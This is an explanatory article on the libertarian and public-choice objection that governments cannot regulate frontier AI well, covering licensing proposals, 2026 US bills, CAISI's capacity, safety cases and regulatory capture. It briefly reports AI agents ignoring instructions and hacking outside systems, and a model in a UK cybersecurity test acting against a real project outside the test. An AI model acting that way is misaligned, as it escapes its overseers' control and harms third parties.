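# The government incompetence objection to regulating frontier AI

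## The argument, its origins and the proposals it targets

The government incompetence objection is an argument against strong state control of frontier AI. It holds that governments lack the knowledge, speed and incentives to regulate frontier AI well, so strict rules would fail, become outdated or make matters worse. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone can hold the objection and still think the models are dangerous. Most of the objection's proponents are libertarians or writers in public choice, the branch of economics that explains the behaviour of officials and voters, like that of firms, by their incentives. Many work at American think tanks such as the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute.

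People who make this objection use it mainly against licensing and pauses. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model. The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation", in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend at least partly on them. A pause is a halt or cap that governments impose on developing more capable models, either nationally or by treaty. The ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 would include one.

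In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Regulators know too little about frontier AI to tell dangerous models from safe ones, or to judge what a refusal would cost.
2. They act too slowly, so their rules describe last year's technology.
3. Their incentives point away from the public good.
4. Therefore licensing or a pause is likely to do worse than lighter alternatives.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because steps 1 to 3 list faults in government while step 4 ranks government against the alternatives. The argument needs a further premise, that those alternatives (liability law, existing agencies, industry codes, voluntary testing, competition) would handle the same dangers better even after counting their own ignorance, delay and bad incentives. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized advocates of regulation for comparing real markets with an ideal government, a habit he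 called the "nirvana approach". An objector who compares real government with ideal markets makes the same error in reverse.

Some proponents do make the comparison, usually as an assertion. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay on the licensing proposals of 2023, concedes that industry best practices would be "imperfect guardrails" but says they would work better than government edicts because insiders know more. This leaves out incentives, since the insiders who know most about a model also earn money by releasing it. How a bad regulator compares with no regulator also depends on how likely and how large the worst accidents are, which steps 1 to 3 don't address.

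### Where the premises come from

The claim about knowledge goes back to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central planning. The facts a planner needs, such as which machine is idle or what a customer would accept instead, are scattered among millions of people, change daily, and are often never written down. No central authority can gather them all, a difficulty known as the knowledge problem. Prices partly solve this problem. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know why it is scarce. Hayek later went further and called competition a "discovery procedure". IEDM's *Markets and Machines* explains that this means markets generate knowledge about what is possible and what people value that would not otherwise exist.

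Hayek's argument is a stronger claim than the everyday complaint that agencies cannot match AI salaries, because money can in principle fix a shortage of engineers but cannot supply facts that do not exist yet. But Hayek was arguing against central direction of a whole economy, and it is not obvious how much of his argument applies to an official who wants to find out whether one model can help someone build a biological weapon. It applies best where a regulator must also estimate how useful the model would be in every industry that might use it, as in a licensing decision that weighs benefits against risks.

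The objection's claim about incentives comes from public choice theory. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it on their own terms. A regulated industry has a great deal at stake and few members to organise, whereas each consumer loses only a little and hardly notices. So the industry lobbies while the public does not, and the rules come to protect established firms, above all by keeping new ones out. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation is bent to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Bruce Yandle added the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists want the law to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to support it. Bootleggers want the same law because they profit when their competitors close for the day. In the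 AI version of the argument, safety campaigners take the role of the Baptists and the leading laboratories that of the bootleggers.

Incentives can also mislead an honest official. Law & Liberty argues that an official who licenses a product that causes trouble will face public anger, but one who rejects a harmless and valuable product will face very little, because nobody misses a product that never reached the market. Capture would make rules too lenient toward big firms, whereas fear of blame would make them too strict for everyone. Both could affect the same agency, but a critic who cites both should say which is likely to be stronger, because otherwise almost any decision will count as confirmation.

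The claim about speed is known as the "pacing problem", the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant and other legal scholars gave the idea its standard treatment in a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Administrative lawyers have a related idea, ossification. Hearings, comment periods and lawsuits make rules so burdensome to revise that agencies put it off, and the rules tend to stay in force after they are out of date. Law & Liberty argues that a detailed AI code would soon be obsolete, while a vague standard would last longer but give officials wide discretion, which would frighten investors.

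### The licensing debate of 2023

Critics began raising the objection against frontier AI regulation after a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the committee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a significant scale. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were suggested as models, and Altman called the latter "a great analogy", according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Senators of both parties liked the idea. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, later published a framework that included a new agency and licensing requirements. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed a less strict bill, and both were negotiating again in 2026.

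Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson replied within three weeks. Their article, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), appeared on 5 June on the blog of the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' association. It makes three arguments, which roughly match the premises above. The first is that a new agency makes sense only if it gathers expertise that nobody else has. Thierer and Chilson grant that AI has "a common core of technical knowledge", but they argue that dozens of existing bodies already have the knowledge needed to judge AI in cars, policing or music, and that an agency with power over all these areas would become "a shadow legislator". The second is that such an agency would invite capture, because the incumbents who helped to write its first rules would gain by raising their rivals' costs. The third is that developers update their systems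 weekly or even daily, so many mandatory audits would be obsolete before the auditors finished.

The argument about expertise has weakened most over time. It works against a regulator of every use of AI, which is what Thierer and Chilson had in mind. It works less well against a regulator of a few companies and a short list of catastrophic risks, because that job mostly requires the common core of technical knowledge. Most federal proposals of 2026 are of this narrower kind. The argument about regulatory capture does not weaken in the same way, and may even be stronger, since a small group of regulated firms is easier to organise.

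Other free-market writers concentrated on Altman's motives. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* pointed out that a company that already has billions behind it can easily recommend licensing. Law & Liberty argued that regulators should wait until they knew how AI might escape human control, which they could not yet know because any such threat was distant. That advice depends on the threat still being distant, and by September 2026 reports of AI agents ignoring instructions and hacking outside systems had become a reason for lawmakers in both parties to demand oversight, according to the Reuters article *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

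Carpenter (2024) took the FDA model seriously and saw the speed of the libertarian response as evidence that FDA-like institutions were under real consideration. He allowed that the critics "may have it right", but first wanted to know what "FDA-style" meant, since people were using the phrase for quite different regimes.

The phrase returned in 2026 from inside a Republican White House. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then indirectly backed away from the remark. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a sequel to the 2023 essay, restates the case by comparing the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to reach registration with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models often come and go. The comparison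 is weaker than it seems because the drug figure counts from discovery and so includes laboratory work and clinical trials as well as the FDA's own review. The relevant number for AI is how long a competent evaluation of a finished model would take.

### What the objection targets in 2026

The executive order that followed set up a voluntary framework rather than a licensing regime. President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That account comes from a lobbying firm's briefing, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking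 abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

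A president might have trouble imposing a licensing requirement alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed with Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. So the dispute over licensing is mostly about what Congress will do.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, meant to gather comments before introduction. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and was formerly the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also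 stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Industry, civil society groups and labour all found reasons to oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan then put the part on frontier models into a separate bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, were among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its duties, which grow with the size of the developer: model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Because none of these is a licence,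 opponents can still object to them on the grounds of regulatory capture or outdated audit standards, but not on the grounds that models would be delayed waiting for a permit.

The Senate draft comes closer to what the objectors fear. Rozen learned of its terms from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The draft would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Thune, now majority leader, was negotiating with Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the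 national laboratories to test the models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified the choice of tester as the main dispute.

A slow or confused agency keeps a model off the market if the model needs a licence, but lets it through if the agency only has a power to block it. The complaint about speed therefore implies lost innovation under licensing and dangerous releases under a blocking power. Critics who turn from licensing to blocking powers need to adjust their argument, because the familiar stories about delayed drugs don't apply to a system that allows release by default.

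Neither chamber's proposal had become law by early December 2026. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame-duck weeks after it. Bills lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

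### How far proponents go

People who share the premises draw different conclusions, and the most sweeping comes from Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, a group that campaigns for limited government. In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, which appeared three days after Trump signed the order, Depp (2026) complains that policymakers in Washington argue only about whether federal or state officials should regulate AI. He would first ask whether government can do it effectively at all, and writes, "The answer is no." He argues that regulators cannot know what AI should become and that, even if they could, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control. He treats each reason as sufficient on its own, and on this view a better-staffed agency would not help.

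Depp's alternative, set out in the March 2026 essay *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, is to rely on users, business customers, reputation and competition to punish unreliable products faster than an agency could. This is plausible for defects that harm the buyer, but much less plausible for a model that helps a stranger design a pathogen, because most of the victims would never have been customers. According to the Committee for Justice's summary of the June article, which refers to "institutional humility" and rules that leave room for experiment, Depp does not quite want a regulatory vacuum. That is hard to reconcile with a flat "no", unless the "no" covers only attempts to steer the technology.

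The R Street position leaves more to government than its rhetoric suggests. Thierer and Chilson would review AI one use at a time, check what markets, reputation and private codes of conduct already handle, and strengthen existing agencies where serious risks remain. Much of this is private governance, meaning rules, tests and audits supplied by private bodies, with or without government oversight. Kevin Frazier, who has written with Thierer on preemption, would have several private evaluators do the testing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts voluntary government testing, shared standards and early access for those who defend computer networks.

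Londoño's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Cato, 2026) discusses a framework for catastrophic AI risks that Cantwell had just proposed. Londoño accepts that a federal statute could benefit consumers and industry, provided it is uniform and preempts state law, because he thinks a patchwork of state rules would be costly and self-defeating. A libertarian can support this without trusting Congress very much, since one imperfect federal law may be better than fifty different state laws.

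Thierer (2025) went further in written testimony to a House subcommittee. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can draw on. He wrote that CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. Two years earlier he had opposed a new AI agency, though he could say with some justification that CAISI tests models and does not license them. But his testimony implies that some officials know more than others and that funding can help, which is incompatible with Depp's version of the knowledge problem.

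## Can regulators know enough and act in time?

The complaint that officials do not understand frontier AI covers three different problems. A government may lack people who can run and interpret a test. It may have the people but not the information, because only the developer has seen the internal test results or the unreleased model. Or the information may not exist yet, because nobody in government or industry knows how to establish that a given model is safe. Better pay and faster hiring would ease the shortage of people, and disclosure rules would reduce secrecy, but only research can help with the third problem.

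### Staff, money and two testing institutes

Pay is the most familiar obstacle to hiring. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, reports in its brief *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell their shares in technology companies. The brief lists several ways around these limits, including special pay for critical posts and the authority, through 2028, to hire AI specialists directly.

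Britain's experience suggests that lower government pay is less of an obstacle than the gap with industry implies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000, close to the American ceiling. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had tested over 30 models since November 2023, producing the kind of findings a regulator would need. Its testers got round the safeguards of every system they attacked, but for biological misuse the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute also makes mistakes. In July 2026 a model in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against a real software project outside the test.

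The American counterpart, CAISI, has an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes a temporary loan and puts the figure at about $15 million. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

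CAISI also had an unstable year. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has since also served as CAISI's acting director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let the White House soften CAISI's findings, while others hoped it would bring CAISI more influence and money.

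In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume, arguing that open findings help outside researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*). NIST's list of CAISI publications includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, published after the halt, so the Associated Press went too far in reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

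Advocates of regulation reply that weak capacity is a political choice. One example is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other critical systems. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the agency lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, after Trump took office. Its acting director later planned to hire 300. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former Homeland Security official, argued in *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the government should rebuild its expertise.

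Driving out experts does not prove that a government is unable to employ them. But public choice theory concerns the choices governments tend to make, and a licensing law would have to survive administrations that want to deprive the licensing office of resources. The same instability weakens voluntary government testing, the alternative that several objectors accept, because it also depends on CAISI.

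Unlike most critics of central regulation, Ball (2025) does not rely on the hiring argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he mentions pay scales and slow hiring only in a footnote, where he grants that the American and British institutes had by most accounts recruited able people. He stresses instead that agencies adopt new technology slowly, although overseeing AI will probably require using it, and that Congress underfunds even popular work. For example, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but outdated computers.

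Ball still wants the government to know more. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he supported a "robust capacity" in the federal government to evaluate catastrophic misuse. Opponents of heavy regulation have a practical reason to agree. Lawfare warns that if civilian agencies cannot respond to an AI-driven threat, the government may fall back on heavy-handed restrictions.

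### Secrets and open questions

Hiring more staff would not give a government access to information that a company has chosen to keep private. IFP says that companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition, and that the briefings policymakers get tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, CISA still had no access to it.

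A legal duty to disclose would help regulators, although officials would still need to know what to ask for. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends reporting rules partly because governments would build expertise by handling the reports. Ball objects that companies will not trust a regulator with commercial secrets that it, or another agency, might later use against them. He thinks a neutral private body is better placed, and points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members already share safety information. His objection is stronger against voluntary sharing than against a legal duty. Drug companies, for example, give regulators their trade secrets because they cannot sell the drug otherwise.

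A law can also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the agency need not discover a danger for itself. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer might offer:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it from causing one.
- It can be trusted to behave well even though it could cause one.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe.

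The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough. The other three arguments depend on unfinished research. Ball doubts that scientists will ever understand and control these systems perfectly.

If no developer can make a convincing case that its system is safe, requiring that proof amounts to a pause. Many pause advocates would accept that, since they think nobody should build a system that nobody can show is safe. The objectors would say that the rule has blocked a harmless model because nobody knows enough to prove it harmless. Officials with more expertise would not settle this dispute, which is about who should bear the risk while everyone lacks that knowledge.

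Carpenter and Ezell reach a related conclusion about drug-style approval. They argue that it would fit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers copied it in a simple form, for four reasons:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed molecule with a stated dose and use. Developers keep changing a model after release, and customers add tools to it.
- **The uncertainty is deeper.** A clinical trial estimates how often a known kind of harm occurs. For some AI harms nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.
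- **The harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas the damage from an AI system can pass to people and systems that never used it.
- **Many parties share responsibility.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it, so a licence for the first covers only part of the risk.

Even a perfectly staffed agency would face all four difficulties. They count against approving a model once and then leaving it alone, but much less against continuous oversight. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and they expect that better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems.

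### How long rules take

A 1993 executive order directs American agencies to allow at least 60 days for public comment on most proposed rules. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A 60-day comment period that opened on the day of the first release would have had about 11 days left when the fourth came out. Comment periods for voluntary guidance can be almost as long. NIST's draft framework for evaluating AI systems, announced on 10 August, was open for comment until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

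The comment period is usually a small part of the time it takes to make a rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it looked at 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010, which took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

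The best-known statistical tests do not confirm ossification, although these figures seem to. In 2010, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published the first of these tests, which covered federal rules from 1983 to 2006. They used an event-history model, which estimates how an agency's chance of finishing a rule changes over time, to compare rules under heavier and lighter procedural requirements. Extra procedures did not generally slow agencies down. They were associated with faster completion at first, but this association faded and could reverse for proposals pending for a long time.

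Their second study, in 2012, examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, when Congress, presidents and courts added many procedural demands. If the ossification thesis were right, these demands should have led the department to issue fewer rules and take longer over them. The Yackees found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that they did.

Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, replied that same year that the Interior Department was a poor test because most of its rules are routine, while ossification affects the costly and controversial ones. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an ordinary rule can go through quickly while a contested one takes a decade. A binding rule on frontier AI would almost certainly be contested. Neither of the Yackees' studies could count rules that officials never proposed because they expected a long fight. The studies therefore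 refute the broad claim that American agencies can no longer make rules in reasonable time, but they offer little reassurance about frontier AI.

The stronger reply is that a regulator can write a procedure once and apply it to many models, instead of writing a new rule for each. Its speed then depends on how long one evaluation takes, and a CAISI assessment provides a rough figure. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment on 17 July, 31 days later. CAISI compared the model's abilities with those of American models and tested how well it resisted attempts to hijack it or get round its safeguards. This was easier than a licensing decision, because anyone could download the model and CAISI did not have to rule on whether it was safe to release, but CAISI is also a small office without much money.

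A month per review would be a heavy burden if each of the weekly updates that Thierer and Chilson pointed to needed its own review. A workable licence would have to exempt minor changes, and someone would have to decide which changes are minor.

### Thresholds, companies and transparency

Some rules do go out of date, and fixed computing thresholds are the clearest case. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The usual estimate of training compute is

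C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model underneath the R1 reasoning model of January 2025, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, for a model that many people compared with the best American systems of the time.

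Gains in efficiency widen the gap each year. If developers need only a quarter as much computing each year for the same result, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because smaller companies eventually cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for the largest ones. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by allowing the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate models that fall below it.

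Ball's answer is to regulate the company. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would apply to developers that meet a test, such as spending more than a set amount on AI research and development, and would cover their security, internal processes and all their models. Regulators would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The law would also cover models that a company uses internally before release, which a focus on deployment leaves out, according to Lawfare. A spending threshold could still miss a capable newcomer that spends little, which is a reason to combine it with tests of what models can do.

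California's frontier AI law of 2025 mixes the two approaches. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. New York's law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois also has a transparency law.

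Transparency laws require much less of officials than licensing would. The company writes the safety plan, and the state mainly has to check that the company published it and told the truth about following it. The objection that regulators know too little therefore applies least to this form of regulation. But the state cannot use these laws to stop a company whose plan is honest but inadequate. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe will find them too weak, however well they work.

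### Licensed private evaluators

Another reply is that governments are short of expertise but could license private regulators that have it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes that the regulators had to achieve, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

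Ball's version is voluntary. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body and would in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. He argues that philanthropists would pay for such bodies even if Congress would not, and that competition would keep the country from relying on a monopoly regulator.

Both versions must stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. Checking results is harder. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't compare evaluators by counting catastrophes that might happen once in decades. It would have to judge the evaluators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it was trying to do without.

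The version most popular in Washington is named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) argues from the history of securities regulation that a "FINRA for AI" would slowly turn into a federal agency. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. A later law extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor. Because self-regulation left gaps, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review, change and add to the private bodies' rules.

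Frazier thinks the Constitution also limits private regulation. Congress generally cannot give coercive power to a private body without public supervision. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could keep models off the market might likewise be unlawful if the government supervised it only lightly, but close supervision would bring the appeals and delays that private regulation was supposed to avoid.

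He would instead split the work among several specialised private bodies, each answering to an existing agency. One for cybersecurity might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. They would set standards, test models and carry out audits. Decisions to impose penalties or block a release would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after prompt independent review. CAISI would keep the agencies informed, decide which models the system covers and set the minimum standard for evaluations.

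The split makes constitutional sense, but it still requires competent officials. Frazier writes that existing government institutions are "poorly equipped" to evaluate the risks of frontier models, yet he relies on agency expertise to supervise the private bodies. His cybersecurity evaluators would answer to an agency that has lost almost a third of its staff, and the common standards would come from CAISI, which has had no permanent director since July.

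## Would capture, caution or politics distort the rules?

An agency that understood frontier AI perfectly could still make bad rules if its officials had bad incentives. Critics worry that the industry will capture the agency, that officials will be too cautious because they fear blame, and that politicians will use the rules to treat companies they dislike worse than similar ones.

### Who would capture the regulator?

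In a 2026 article, R Street applies the theories of Stigler and Yandle to AI. Safety advocates, many of them sincere, persuade lawmakers that AI needs strict rules. Lawmakers then need technical help to write those rules, and the large developers have the experts, lobbyists and contacts. These developers can shape the details, for example by defining legal categories so that the burden falls on other firms. The cost of complying falls hardest on new companies because much of it is fixed. A hypothetical compliance programme costing $10 million a year would use up 0.1% of a $10 billion company's revenue but 20% of a $50 million company's.

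R Street argues that competition gives AI companies a motive to capture regulation. The technical lead has changed hands repeatedly among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A company under that pressure would gain a lot from a rule that slowed its rivals.

The step about fixed costs is the weakest in the argument when the rules cover only frontier AI. A law can exempt small firms, as California does with its heaviest duties, and a company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay for an audit. Delay is a more serious barrier, because a six-month wait hurts a start-up with one product and limited cash more than a company with other income. The argument is therefore stronger against licences, which can delay a release, than against reporting duties.

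From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Over the years, the industry got these conditions weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

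Part of this story depends on scarcity. Two stations cannot share a frequency in the same place, so a licence for one shuts out the other, whereas a government could license any number of safe AI models. But the licence conditions eroded for reasons unrelated to scarcity, and the same could happen with AI licences. Wheeler still wants binding standards for everyone who offers AI, and a new expert agency to enforce them.

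Ball worries about pressure from outside the AI industry. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written in 2024 about a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, he imagines an office set up to prevent AI catastrophes. No catastrophe comes, and the staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The office has no power over education, but it regulates the models that the parents use. It examines the developers' safety certificates more closely, and perhaps demands internal records or sues. The grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

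Ball offers this as a hypothetical. It is plausible because general-purpose models compete with so many organised professions. A narrow legal definition of catastrophic risk would slow the drift, though legislators could widen the definition later. One reader commented under the essay that without such an agency, a scandal would lead to a broader law, written in a panic and open to the same pressures.

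Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a policy captured when it results from industry influence and harms the public interest. Their definition also covers cases where companies prevent a law from passing. The 17 policy experts they interviewed, from universities, government and civil society, worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described lobbying, 10 described influence over academic research and nine described the selective release of information. These counts record what the experts believe and do not measure influence, and the sample excluded people who work in the industry.

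A bill that Anthropic drafted fits this wider definition better than it fits R Street's account. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

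On R Street's account, a leading developer should want strict rules that its rivals cannot afford, but the draft proposed light rules for everyone. The draft is not law, so it shows an attempt to influence policy rather than a captured policy. It is consistent with public choice theory, which predicts only that companies will seek rules that profit them. On that theory, though, the danger of capture is not an argument for fewer rules, because fewer rules may be what the companies want.

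### The cost of caution

A small example with invented numbers shows how fear of blame could distort an official's decisions. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1 to society and releasing a dangerous one costs 99. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, society should block it when

99 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means whenever p is above 1%. Now suppose an official takes the full blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the benefit that a refusal destroys. A developer has the opposite problem. It keeps the full benefit of a release but bears a tenth of the harm, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before it could compensate every victim.

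| Who decides | Benefit they feel | Harm they feel | They block when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Cautious official | 0.1 | 99 | about 0.1% |
| Developer | 1 | 9.9 | about 9% |

The official is ten times too strict and the developer about nine times too lenient, but the developer's worst mistake does more harm. The official's worst mistake is to refuse a model with a danger of just over 0.1%, a loss to society of about 0.9, while the developer's is to release one with a danger of just under 9.2%, a loss of about 8. Needless refusals could still do more damage in total if nearly all models fall between 0.1% and 1%. Critics who describe only the official's incentives leave out the developer's, which matter more as the possible harm grows.

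Drug regulation has the best measurements of the harm from official caution, though critics also cite environmental permitting and nuclear power. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the change to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the market. He predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade, but the actual number was about 16. After subtracting the money patients saved on useless drugs from the value of the missing ones, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

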